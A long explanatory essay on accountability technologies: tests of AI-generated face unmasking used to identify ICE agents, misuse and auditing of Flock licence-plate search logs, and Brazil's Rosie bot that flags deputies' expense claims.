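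*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026), prompted by the Minneapolis case, tests how closely the guesses match the real faces. Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 faces and had ChatGPT and Gemini restore them all and Grok restore 80 of them. Face-recognition software then scored each restored face's similarity to the original on a scale from −1 to 1. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. The restored faces scored 0.52 with Gemini, 0.51 with Grok and 0.34 with ChatGPT.

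A second test used photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks. ChatGPT's unmasked versions scored 0.41 against the senators' official portraits, and Gemini's scored 0.37. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who tries once may therefore end up with a quite different suspect from someone who tries ten times.

These scores are well above those for strangers, so Gizmodo went too far in comparing an unmasked image to a random photo from the internet. The eyes and brow are real, or nearly so, and provide some information about identity, which may be why ICE List's method sometimes leads to the right person.

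It is still a poor basis for a search. Cooper and Farid set the software's threshold at several levels of strictness and counted how often it failed to recognise the right person:

| Chance that two strangers match | Right person missed, two real photographs | Right person missed, senator unmasked by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0049% | 52.3% |

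Suppose a search engine compares an unmasked image with 100 million faces at the strictest of these settings. If generated faces match strangers about as often as real ones do, the search would return about 100 strangers, and more than half the time it would miss the right person. A looser setting would include the right person more often, but among thousands or even a million strangers. A user who picks the most convincing face from such results can easily identify the wrong person, such as a gun-shop owner in another state.

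The senators may even have been easy cases, since they are famous and the models may have been trained on many pictures of them. Better models will presumably draw more realistic faces, but those faces won't necessarily be more accurate, because the photo doesn't show what the mask covers.

Unlike a photograph of a masked face, a blurred photograph still contains traces of every feature. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), AI enhancement raised recognition accuracy on degraded pictures by 55 percentage points. But *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that AI restoration helps only under some conditions, and that a picture can look better to people without being any better for matching.

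Research on recognizing masked faces has had mixed results. In *Learning Representations for Masked Facial Recovery* (2022), a model built to reconstruct the covered part of a face helped recognition software tell whether two pictures showed the same person. In *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations* (2024), filling in the covered part sometimes made recognition worse than leaving it covered. The generated part may help software designed for whole faces, but it adds no evidence about who the person is.

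The better approach is to compare only the visible features with photographs of likely candidates. The Belarusian system from 2020 worked roughly this way, using photos from social media. This method can only find people whose pictures are already in the collection, though, and the people asking Grok for help had no idea who the agent was.

### How reporters found the real name

Reporters had the agent's name by the day after the shooting, without using face recognition. At a news conference on the day Good died, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem mentioned that a car had dragged the same officer the previous June. Reporters connected this to a case from Bloomington, a Minneapolis suburb, in which a jury had convicted a driver of assaulting a federal officer. DHS confirmed the match, according to NPR's *What we know one day after the killing of Renee Good* (2026). The indictment left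 out the officer's name, but it appeared in other court records, including the jury instructions. A law-enforcement source also confirmed the name to the Star Tribune (2026).

While strangers were accusing its publisher of the shooting, the newspaper was among the first to name the right man. It relied on an official's remark, a court file and a person with inside knowledge, any of which could have contradicted the others. The false name was probably based on a single invented picture. Finding someone who resembled that picture could not confirm the name, because the search looked for people who resembled it.

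The reporters were also lucky. Most masked agents have never been the victim in a criminal trial, and officials don't usually give such a precise clue about someone they are trying to keep anonymous.

### The case for naming officers

An officer nobody can identify is hard to discipline, sue or prosecute. American courts often let people sue an unknown officer under a placeholder name and learn the real name later, but this takes time and a lawyer, and the agency holds the records needed to identify the officer. Public pressure can be the only quick alternative.

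After Good's death, Minnesota's state investigators withdrew from the case because federal authorities had cut off their access to the evidence. ABC News reported in *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026) that state prosecutors obtained key evidence only in July 2026. Wild and Riess (2026) reported in *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials* that Good's family sued the government that October. By then, the agent's name had been public for almost nine months.

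The Star Tribune said it named the agent because he was a government employee in a high-profile federal investigation. Minnesota agencies normally release the names of state and local officers involved in shootings, but the state's disclosure law doesn't bind federal agents. Naming him was a modest step and easy to defend, since the newspaper in effect treated a federal agent as the state would have treated a Minneapolis police officer.

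Naming somebody merely for working at ICE is much harder to defend. About 2,500 of the people in the January leak were support staff. Skinner wants ICE List to lead eventually to legal accountability, but he also sees it as a "public boycott portal" that lets communities refuse service to the people on it. Those people may have done nothing wrong, and the site offers them no hearing.

### The case against, and the evidence of harm to officers

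ICE says that its agents wear masks for safety and that lists of names put their lives in danger. A name is often enough to find a home address, because American data brokers sell such details cheaply. Skinner concedes this, although he publishes no addresses and discourages doxxing (publishing private details so that others can find a person). Undercover officers are most at risk, and a police department can't warn them about a match that a stranger has made at home.

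Users can also skip any check on a tool of this kind. ICE List has volunteers who review results, but nobody reviewed the Grok pictures before people began sending threats. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers*, which predates Good's death, harshly criticizes masked agents and calls for an outright ban on their masks, but opposes using AI to unmask them on the grounds that innocent people will get hurt.

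Evidence that these tools have harmed officers is thin. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, said that people had posted agents' addresses and protested outside his own home. His account of the protests is first-hand, but he was the public head of the agency, and no one needed software to identify him. DHS has spoken of a huge rise in assaults and death threats against agents but has not shown how many resulted from the publication of an agent's name. The Los Angeles police union sued the owner of another website, alleging that the site used officers' portraits to place bounties on them, according to Blaze Media's *'Killer cop' website allegedly places bounties on officers*.

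In lawsuits against several states that want to ban masks, the Justice Department blamed ICESpy and ICE List for helping people dox agents. WIRED found that the complaints included no numbers. A spokesperson said that people had used such tools to harass officers, but did not answer a request for a concrete example involving ICESpy. IBTimes UK's *ICE List Fallout* found no confirmed evidence that ICE List had published precise home addresses.

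Some harm may well not have become public, since a threatened agent might tell only a supervisor. But the government has access to those reports and a strong incentive to publicise the worst of them. The clearest documented harm from an attempt to unmask an agent with AI was to two men who had never worked for ICE. The newspaper publisher could answer his accusers in print, but the gun-shop owner had lost his own account and had to reply from his shop's Facebook page.

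## Licence-plate cameras and the public search of police search logs

Activists trying to identify masked agents had to rely on leaks, tips and invented faces, whereas a police officer can often find out where somebody has been driving by typing in a number plate. Licence-plate readers are cameras that record passing vehicles' plates, with times and places, in a searchable database. The largest American network belongs to the company Flock Safety. Flock also keeps a search log, which records who searched the database, when and for what stated reason.

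Journalists, campaigners and ordinary drivers have obtained many of these logs and used them to catch officers who were following their former partners. The logs have also exposed people the police were looking for.

### How a search works

The Washington Post investigated Flock in August 2026, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, started with an Android phone in a rainproof box, which he hung up to protect his Atlanta neighbourhood from thieves. The company now has more than 120,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion plates a month. Contracts list a price of around $3,000 per camera per year. Police, homeowners' associations and shopping centres all lease the cameras.

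Each camera photographs every car that passes and sends the picture to Flock's servers. Image-recognition software reads the plate, even at night or in heavy rain, and notes the make, model and colour. Officers can type in a plate to see where and when cameras recorded it or, if they don't have a plate, search by appearance, such as for any white minivan with bumper stickers. A "convoy" search finds vehicles that travel together. Officers can also put a plate on a hot list, and the system alerts them whenever a camera records it.

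The system prompts users for a reason when they search but usually doesn't require a warrant. Each agency decides which of its staff get a login and which other agencies may search its cameras. Many agencies share theirs nationwide, so a single search can cover thousands of local networks. In August 2026, Flock cut the default period for keeping records from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their old period, and agencies can store data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

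### What police credit the cameras with

Flock says its cameras help officers solve more than a million crimes a year. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) adds that in July 2026 alone they helped find over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Elsewhere, however, the company has described the million as crimes its cameras helped officers investigate. Many investigations fail, so the number of crimes solved may be lower.

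Atlanta's police chief said that plate searches were connected to 62.2% of the city's homicides in 2026 and 32.1% of its vehicle-related arrests, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). A detective who can search for free in a few seconds will do so in most serious cases, so these shares mainly show how often police use the system. Measuring how many cases it solved would require comparing similar crimes or similar cities with and without the cameras. Flock and the Atlanta police both have an interest in the answer, and neither offered such a comparison with their figures.

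Still, a national record of where cars have been has very likely helped some people. Langley describes the case of a kidnapped girl in Tennessee whose abductor police stopped with Flock's help. Critics mostly don't dispute such cases, but they object that police can search everyone's movements without a judge's approval.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is the fullest public list of abuses of automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs). The institute is a law firm that is suing Norfolk and San Jose over warrantless plate searches, so it has a side in the dispute, but it bases its entries on news reports and public records. The list grew from 197 incidents in early September 2026 to 279 by mid-October. Most entries cover one officer or one mistaken stop, however many searches were involved. Part of the rise comes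 from departments that had begun to check old logs, so the count is weak evidence of whether abuse is becoming more common.

In the best-known case, the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, searched for the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The former girlfriend couldn't understand how he always knew where she had been, so she put up cameras at home and had a mechanic check her car for a tracker three times. In July 2024 he admitted to using "a Flock camera" and promised never to look again. She later checked her plate on a public website and found hundreds of searches over about 13 months, many between midnight and 4 a.m.

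She had seen no point in complaining to the local police, because the chief ran them. In August 2025 a judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. The local sheriff's office then passed the case to state investigators, who arrested the chief that November, but he died before trial.

Other officers made far more searches. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony counts. He had allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. The department switched off all its Flock cameras. In Greenfield, Indiana, a deputy faces over 400 charges for more than 6,000 searches. Not all of these cases have reached a verdict.

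The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused by early August, 46 of them users of Flock and the rest users of competing products. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. One of Flock's investors called the total "infinitesimally small". Fifty officers is about one for every 2,800 of Flock's 140,000 active users, but that ratio includes only those who were caught, and nobody knows how many others there are.

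### A search for a woman who had an abortion

Some of the most disturbing searches were official police work. In Texas, an official in Johnson County typed "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason for two searches. The second covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras, in nearly every part of the country, according to a review of 2025 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The police said they were searching for a missing person. Documents obtained by the EFF show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and had asked prosecutors about possible charges. The Institute for Justice says the woman's abusive partner had prompted the search.

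Unlike in the Braselton case, the official made only two searches and typed an honest reason. Software that looks for obsessive behaviour would probably have missed the searches. The case became public because the reason was so frank, and an official who had typed "missing person" might never have drawn attention.

### Wrong plates and wrong lists

People can also be harmed when everyone involved is acting in good faith. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, arrived at a couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn because a Flock camera had mistaken their truck for one in a road-rage incident. In DeKalb County, Georgia, police stopped a driver twice after cameras wrongly flagged her new car as uninsured. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers pulled over an innocent person at gunpoint because the car was on a list by mistake, an error that better cameras would not have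 prevented.

Langley writes that people report fewer than nine errors for every million alerts. The software attaches a confidence score to each reading and sends no alert when the score is low. An officer is then supposed to compare the alert with the plate before stopping anyone. But Langley's figure counts only reported errors. An officer who sees that a plate doesn't match and drives on may not report it, and a driver stopped by mistake may not know that a camera was the cause.

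As with face recognition, even rare errors add up at this scale. If the software misread only one plate in a million as that of a wanted car, 20 billion readings a month would still produce 20,000 false alerts. The most important safeguard is therefore for the officer to look at the plate, which takes almost no effort and is much easier than checking a face.

### What the logs contain

Flock's customers can download their logs as spreadsheets. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide by the website on which the woman in Georgia checked her plate, describes three versions:

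| Log | Whose searches it lists | Officer's name | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation log | The agency's own users | Yes, often shortened | Yes |
| Network log | Other agencies that searched this agency's cameras | Hidden | Hidden |
| Public portal log | The agency's own users | A random ID at most | No |

The organisation and network logs also have columns for the time of the search, the number of cameras, the stated reason, the case number and any filters the officer used. Flock hid the names and plates in the network log only after a leak.

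The network log is unusual among police records because a nationwide search leaves a record with every agency whose cameras it covered. A department can refuse to release its own log, but a department in another state can still release its copy.

Anyone can file a public-records request for these files, and the guide offers sample wording. Agencies typically have two to five weeks to respond. Some reply that they don't know where their logs are, and others say that a release would endanger investigations. In a September 2025 guide for its customers, Flock advises them to consider removing plates, reasons and case numbers. It also suggests negotiating a shorter period and asking whether they can charge a fee in advance.

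### How the EFF searched the logs for protests

The EFF used such requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. Its analysts checked the reason field for words related to demonstrations and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches. Nineteen agencies had run dozens related to the "No Kings" rallies against the Trump administration. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches. An officer in Tempe, Arizona, gave "ATL No Kings Protest" as the reason ("ATL" means "attempt to locate") and appears to have looked for any red vehicle in a certain period. Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for one Tennessee car with the reason "protest veh".

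Hundreds of protest-related searches are a tiny share of 12 million, and some had good reasons. One officer in Arizona was following up a threat to throw rocks, and an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches about a tip that somebody planned to harm protesters. The EFF openly acknowledges this. But the method finds only searches where the officer typed a word that pointed to a protest. In about 2.4 million searches, or 20% of the total, the reason given was something like "investigation", "suspect" or "query", and there is no way to tell how many of those concerned a protest.

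A similar EFF analysis found that more than 80 agencies had used "roma" or a slur for Romani people as a search reason, often without naming a crime. Apparently none of the thousands of agencies whose cameras these searches covered had objected. When the EFF asked, police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their searches concerned a single suspected fraud but agreed that the language was wrong. Fairfax County, Virginia, which ran more than 150 such searches, defended the terms as existing case names.

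The EFF also had to correct its list. It dropped one agency that said the word was a person's name, and it had wrongly attributed a term to the police in Eugene, Oregon. These were small mistakes, but they show why analysts should ask a department to explain a one-word entry before they publish an accusation based on it.

The results led two members of Congress to open an inquiry into Flock and some cities to cancel their contracts. The Illinois secretary of state also began an audit after the EFF showed that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois data, in violation of state law.

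### A website where drivers can look themselves up

The EFF publishes its findings, while Cris van Pelt built a website, Have I Been Flocked, that lets people search for themselves. It combines logs that agencies have released, and in early September 2026 it covered 243,064,216 searches and 4,686,527 plates. Drivers can enter a plate to see whether it appears in the logs.

A result means somebody typed that plate into Flock's system. It doesn't mean that police stopped or suspected the driver, or that a camera ever photographed the car, and the person who searched may not have been a police officer. A driver whose plate doesn't appear can't be sure nobody searched for it, because most agencies have released no logs and a log can take months or years to arrive.

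The site uses software for several jobs that would be impossible by hand. Flock's logs often shorten names to something like "K. Zac", so the site compares them with police employment records to find the full name. Have I Been Flocked's *Police Employment Information* notes that this can fail, for example when the records are incomplete or the user isn't a police officer. A wrong match could put an innocent officer's name beside a suspicious search, so readers should treat these names as leads to confirm with the department.

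Officers also type other people's details into the reason field. Have I Been Flocked's *Responsible Transparency* explains how the site tries to remove surnames, birth dates, phone numbers and street addresses. The site searches for fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and uses a machine-learning model to find names that follow no pattern.

The site also scores how unusual each search is for the officer who made it. Van Pelt, in *Search Anomalies and Account Sharing*, sets out the method. The software first finds the officer's usual working hours, defined as the shortest stretch of the day that contains 85% of that officer's searches. It then compares the number of searches in the hour in question with the officer's average for that time of day:

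*z* = |searches in this hour − average for this hour| / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number normally varies. The software calculates a similar *z* for the number of cameras searched and combines the two:

score = *m* × (1 + 0.5 × *z* for searches + 0.25 × *z* for cameras)

Here *m* is 1 during the officer's usual hours and 5 outside them. Suppose an officer averages five searches an hour, with a standard deviation of two, and then runs eleven in one hour on the usual number of cameras. The *z* for searches is 3, so the score during usual hours is 2.5, which the site labels "elevated". Outside those hours, the same searches would score 12.5, or "critical". Van Pelt's example is a University of Iowa detective who normally worked days but ran about 15 searches in an hour at 2 a.m.

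The method guards against some false alarms by ignoring the hourly count when an officer has made five or fewer searches, and by comparing officers who have little search history to their colleagues. But it labels any search that scores 5 or more an "anomaly", and every search outside an officer's usual hours starts at 5. By definition, up to 15% of each officer's searches fall outside those hours, including any that a detective makes after being called out at night. Van Pelt tells readers to check the sources before drawing firm conclusions. The score can help someone decide which of 243 million rows to read first, but it is far from proof of misconduct.

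### The leak, and the dispute over what to hide

Van Pelt could build the site because a handful of departments had mistakenly released logs without removing the plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Since network logs include other agencies' searches, those few releases exposed millions of searches by thousands of departments, and with them many active investigations. Anyone with the files could see the plate, the officer's name, the time and the reason for each search. A suspect could check whether the police were looking for his car, and a violent man could check whether his wife had gone to the police.

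Flock responded by pressuring the companies that hosted the site. It claimed that van Pelt had violated its intellectual property and that his site posed "an immediate threat to public safety". The site stayed online. Flock also removed officers' names and the plates from network logs. 404 Media later reported that police were told to be as vague as permissible about why they used Flock. That advice protects real investigations if another log leaks, but it also makes it harder to spot an officer with no real investigation.

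The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes Flock's network, also thought the leak was harmful. In an article that the ACLU of Georgia carried, it warned that abusive partners, stalkers and business rivals could use the data. It blamed the police for the release and accepted that websites may publish what agencies have given them. It argued that police should remove plate numbers before releasing logs but keep the purposes of searches public, and that people should be able to request records about themselves.

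Van Pelt, in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, replied angrily that this would hide the only evidence that had worked. On the day the ACLU published its recommendation in February 2026, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer with misusing the system. One of his victims had found the searches on van Pelt's site. A police audit then counted 55 searches for that person's plate and 124 for another in two months, and the officer had entered "investigation" as the reason every time. Van Pelt also doubts that drivers could request their own records in practice. About 6,000 agencies hold them, so drivers wouldn't know which to ask, and they might have to send Flock a copy of their identity papers.

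He also argues that if search logs are too sensitive to publish, photographs of everyone's cars must be too sensitive for police to collect, so either both should be banned or neither should. This is his weaker argument, because a photograph of a car on a public road shows where it was, while an entry in a search log may also show that the police suspect its owner of a crime.

But he is right about Milwaukee, where the victim could not have found the searches if the departments had removed the plates, as the ACLU recommends. The ACLU's worry also applies to the site itself. It shows code numbers instead of plate numbers, but anyone who knows a former partner's plate can type it in.

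A better compromise would be for agencies to replace each plate and each officer's name with a code that stays the same throughout the log. An outsider could then see that one user had searched for one car 400 times, without learning whose car it was, and could ask the department to investigate. Flock's public portals once identified users by such codes, but van Pelt says the company has removed them. Victims would still need a way to look up their own plates, perhaps after proving they own the car.

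### Flock's audit tool and the arrests in Georgia

In 2025 Langley told Forbes, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a feature that does some of that policing. It compares searches with an agency's typical usage and alerts an administrator to unusual ones, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). It looks for repeated searches of one plate, bursts of activity in the middle of the night and, according to Kantra (2026), searches for the same plate under several different case numbers. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them.

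On 6 July 2026 the Georgia Bureau of Investigation announced that it had arrested five former officers from the city of Albany after an internal audit of Flock searches. Flock (2026) credited its own tool in a press release two days later. Woodard (2026) reported in *Georgia Cops Keep Getting Arrested And Fired For Illegally Using Flock Cameras* that 17 officers in the state had lost their jobs and faced charges by 22 July.

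The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) reported that Savannah had fired six police employees after the software flagged possible misuse, and that DeKalb County had suspended eight. FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reported that investigators arrested three former Savannah officers and a former civilian employee in August. The sheriff of Bibb County said that the tool had uncovered three deputies who were tracking people they had relationships with.

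Georgia is one of at least eight states where misuse of a plate reader is a crime in itself, so its high numbers don't show that its officers behave worse than others. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day and said he was testing the system. The state's attorney general said he couldn't prosecute because Idaho has no such offence, and he has since been working with legislators to change the law.

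About a third of Flock's police customers had switched the tool on by mid-August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that, roughly a week after the Post's investigation, the company announced that all of them must do so by the end of 2026. Flock will also require a case number for every search except in emergencies, when an administrator must review the search afterwards. Langley has promised automatic lockouts for users who behave abnormally. He said he had expected local politicians to make the optional safeguards compulsory, but they hadn't. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of cities and agencies had dropped Flock by then, so the company also had commercial reasons to act.

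Flock presents the arrests as proof that its safeguards work. The ACLU (2026) answered that no independent evaluator has tested the tool. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether the tool catches 5% of them or 95%. Flock could partly answer this by running the tool on old logs from departments where victims or reporters had already exposed an officer's misuse, and publishing how many of those officers it flags. This test would leave out abuse that nobody has noticed, but it would be far better evidence than a list of successes.

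The tool also sends its alerts to an administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. If the tool had existed when the Braselton chief ran his searches, the alerts might have gone to him. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and his deputy resigned in August 2026 over allegations that they had tracked the chief's ex-wife.

### Who found the cases

The Institute for Justice argued in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* that internal investigations had first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it had collected. Most came to light when victims complained, usually about stalking in general. The individual cases show what each group had to work with:

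| Who noticed first | What they had | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Messages that revealed too much, or a plate check on Have I Been Flocked | The Braselton chief; the Milwaukee officer; an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, whose ex-girlfriend went to a different police department |
| Reporters and civic groups | Released search logs | A deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, accused of 300 searches; an officer in Georgetown, Indiana; an officer in Joplin, Missouri |
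| The departments | Internal audits, in some cases with Flock's tool | Officers in Albany, Savannah and Bibb County; an officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, with 28 searches in ten days |

The Joplin officer had logged 542 "test" searches over ten months. According to The Drive, a local group, Deflock Joplin, identified the pattern using van Pelt's site and reported it to the police, who investigated. In Georgetown, a Washington Post reporter noticed the pattern.

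Internal audits have become a much more important source of cases since the spring of 2026, so the institute's claim describes the earlier cases better than the recent ones. Audits also seem to catch different officers. The five Albany officers faced between one and eleven counts of misuse each, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of searches in the worst stalking cases. A victim is unlikely to notice a single search, and she has nothing to complain about if the officer never acts on what he sees, but an audit can still catch him. Victims and outsiders are more useful where the officer controls the audit or the department doesn't check.

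Auditors can also misuse the system. In Milwaukee, the detective who audited the accused officer's searches was later charged himself, after a separate investigation found that he had misused Flock to watch somebody.

Outsiders can still scrutinize police searches after Flock's changes to the network logs, though van Pelt had predicted that similar cases would almost certainly go unnoticed. In September 2026 reporters in Florida found unusual patterns in search logs that led to charges against the Pinellas deputy and a sergeant in Indian River County. But an outsider who wants both names and plates must now usually ask the department that employs the officers, which can refuse or delay.

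### What a log can't show

A log records the reason an officer typed, which may have little to do with the actual reason for the search. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons entered for 230,000 searches over two years. The three most common were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which together made up nearly a third. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, according to Deflock Joplin, 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. When Flock introduced a filter in 2025 to block forbidden purposes, officers found that it accepted "hehehe". The company later replaced the text box with a menu, but officers can still select a false reason.

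A case number is better than a stated reason for a search, because a supervisor can open the file and check whether the car is relevant to the case. This works only if somebody does check. Jay Stanley of the ACLU thinks compulsory case numbers would help a department that is "well-managed enough to care".

These weaknesses make it hard to interpret a clean audit. In November 2026 Atlanta's police department announced that it had examined 115,578 searches from the year so far and found 99.93% of them within policy. It set aside the other 79 for investigation, which it expected to finish within 60 days. If the reviewers mostly checked that each search had an acceptable reason, they would have passed all of the Milwaukee officer's searches. The percentage also gives little indication of how many officers were involved, since one person or 79 could have made the 79 searches.

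A log also cannot settle a dispute over motive. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) reports that a detective in Milton lost his job after searching for his wife's plate seven times, and that his lawyer says it was a medical emergency. Checking that claim requires evidence such as phone calls or hospital records.

Sometimes the name in the log is also wrong. In Indianapolis, prosecutors accuse an officer of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Van Pelt's site looks for shared logins by listing accounts active at hours no single person would work, but an officer who borrows a login occasionally won't stand out.

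An officer can also track a car without searching for it repeatedly, by adding it to a hot list that alerts him each time a camera detects it. A Florida deputy allegedly used Guardian, a competitor to Flock, in this way to track the car of an actress he had met while guarding the set of a television show, and then sped after her to pull her over. Flock records additions to hot lists in a separate event log, so anyone who requests only the search logs will miss them.

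## Rosie, the Brazilian program that checks politicians' expenses

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, routinely publishes its members' expense claims, including images of the receipts, whereas Flock's police customers often release their search logs late, with parts removed, or not at all. Deputies can claim back meals, flights, fuel, car rental and other costs from an allowance for parliamentary work. In 2016 a group of programmers began checking these claims with software, in a project called Operação Serenata de Amor ("Operation Love Serenade"). Serenata de Amor is also a Brazilian sweet, and according to HackerNoon the name alludes to Sweden's "Toblerone affair", in which a politician bought groceries, including a Toblerone, with an official credit card.

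Cuducos and Córdova (2019), two members of the project, wrote in *Rosie the Robot* that the Chamber receives more than 20,000 expense claims a month. According to HackerNoon, four employees process them. If both figures are right, each employee has about two minutes per claim. The project's program, Rosie, checks the same claims and flags the suspicious ones.

The first crowdfunding campaign raised 80,424 reais (then about 24,700 dollars) from 1,286 people, which paid a team of eight for three months. Odilla and Mattoni report this in *Unveiling the layers of data activism*, for which they interviewed the founders, volunteers and followers. One founder told them the group started with the Chamber because its data were better organised.

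### Which checks are rules and which learn from data

The programmers studied the Chamber's rules on expenses, thought of ways to get around each one, and looked for the traces this would leave in the data. *Using Machine Learning and Open Data to Report 216 Brazilian Congresspeople* (Musskopf, 2018), a talk by one of the founders, lists the resulting ideas. The project's documentation (Serenata de Amor) describes Rosie's checks as machine-learning classifiers, but several are plain rules.

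To check monthly limits, the program adds up a deputy's claims in a category and compares the total with the limit. To find irregular companies, it checks the federal tax register for the business that issued the receipt and flags, for example, a meal from a restaurant that had already closed. It also applies a rule to find election spending, which the allowance doesn't cover. These checks can go wrong if a date or a register entry is wrong, but anyone can follow the reasoning.

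Checking meal prices takes a different method, because no rule fixes the price of a lunch. The program sorts restaurants into groups with similar prices, learns what deputies usually claim there and flags claims far above that. It doesn't need to be told which past claims were dishonest, so it avoids the shortage of proven corruption cases that Köbis and colleagues worried about. But it only finds unusual claims, so if every deputy overcharged at the same restaurant, high prices there would look normal.

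The check that Musskopf calls "time travelers" looks for purchases too far apart for one person to have made them. One deputy claimed for three lunches separated by 4,031 kilometres. The check learns from past claims how far apart purchases usually are on days with a given number of claims, and flags days when the distance is extreme. A simpler version needs no learning. If a deputy claims for a meal in his home state at a time when he was recorded as voting in Brasília, the capital, either the vote record or the receipt is misleading.

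Musskopf's list also includes alcohol and car-rental prices. The Chamber doesn't reimburse alcohol, and one receipt in his slides was for beer in Las Vegas. A high total doesn't show whether somebody bought alcohol, so this kind of breach is easiest to confirm by reading the receipt.

### One claim, from the receipt to Twitter

Suppose a deputy claims 190 reais for lunch at a restaurant where deputies' claims average 40 reais, with a standard deviation of 20. The Chamber pays the claim and publishes its details with an image of the receipt. The project's software downloads the new data, and Rosie compares the claim with the others. If Rosie flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average, the limit here is 100 reais, so it adds the lunch to a file of suspicious claims. According to Serenata de Amor's guide to its code, *okfn-brasil/serenata-de-amor*, somebody ran Rosie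 by hand about once a month.

A website called Jarbas imports the file and shows the claim beside the receipt and the reason for the flag. Rosie then posts the claim on Twitter, tags the deputy and links to Jarbas. A reader who opens the receipt may find that the restaurant charged for 12 kilograms of food, as in one of the project's findings. The deputy can't have eaten that alone, and the rules cover only the deputy's own meals. If the receipt instead shows an ordinary lunch and a typing error, the reader can reply that the flag is wrong.

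Rosie may post an accusation before anyone has checked the receipt, but readers can also see the evidence, and the accused deputy has a public platform. A driver stopped because of a wrong plate alert has neither advantage. Still, an accusation against a deputy can spread much faster than a correction.

At first, volunteers reviewed the flags and sent complaints to the Chamber. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024), a study of Serenata and a similar Brazilian project, found that the group began naming politicians on Twitter only after the authorities failed to act as it expected. Odilla and Veloso warn that activists who name politicians may face lawsuits and online abuse.

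### How many flags, complaints and repayments

The published totals differ partly because they count different things at different times. VICE's article on the project, *Scientists Are Using Twitter to Battle Brazil's Congressional Corruption*, apparently from 2017, gives 11,388 flagged expenses. Rights CoLab's description of the project as of 2022 gives more than 8,000. *Operation "Love Serenade"* (Pogrebinschi, 2017), an entry in a database of Latin American civic projects, covers the first complaints.

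| Date and source | Flagged | Sent to the Chamber | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017, Pogrebinschi | Not given | 629 complaints worth 378,000 reais | Deputies ordered to repay in five cases |
| 2017, VICE | 11,388 expenses by 816 politicians | Not given | Not given |
| May 2018, Musskopf | 800,600 euros since 2009 | 629 reports on 216 deputies | 12,600 euros |
| 2022, Rights CoLab | Over 8,000 expenses worth nearly 700,000 dollars | Over 600 reports worth 70,000 dollars | Not given |

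A running total can't fall from 11,388 to about 8,000, so the group must have changed its checks or its way of counting. The VICE article includes expenses that were merely "outliers". It also lists 816 politicians, but Congress has only 594 members, so the list must include former members.

Rights CoLab's figure of 70,000 dollars probably refers to the same complaints to the Chamber as the figure of 378,000 reais. That sum was worth about 116,000 dollars at the 2016 exchange rate but only about 73,000 at the rate of around 2022. These totals give no sign that the volunteers filed many more complaints after the first round.

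It is less clear how many flags were right. Rosie flagged more than 3,000 expenses in its first three months. After reviewing them, volunteers filed complaints about 629, roughly a fifth. The rest weren't all mistakes, since the volunteers had limited time and could choose the clearest cases. Followers on Twitter pointed out false positives, but the group doesn't seem to have published a count of them. These sources also don't give the number of complaints the Chamber answered.

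Musskopf's 12,600 euros, apparently from 136 deputies, comes to about 93 euros per deputy and is less than 2% of the sum the project had questioned. Some deputies apologised publicly and promised to repay the money.

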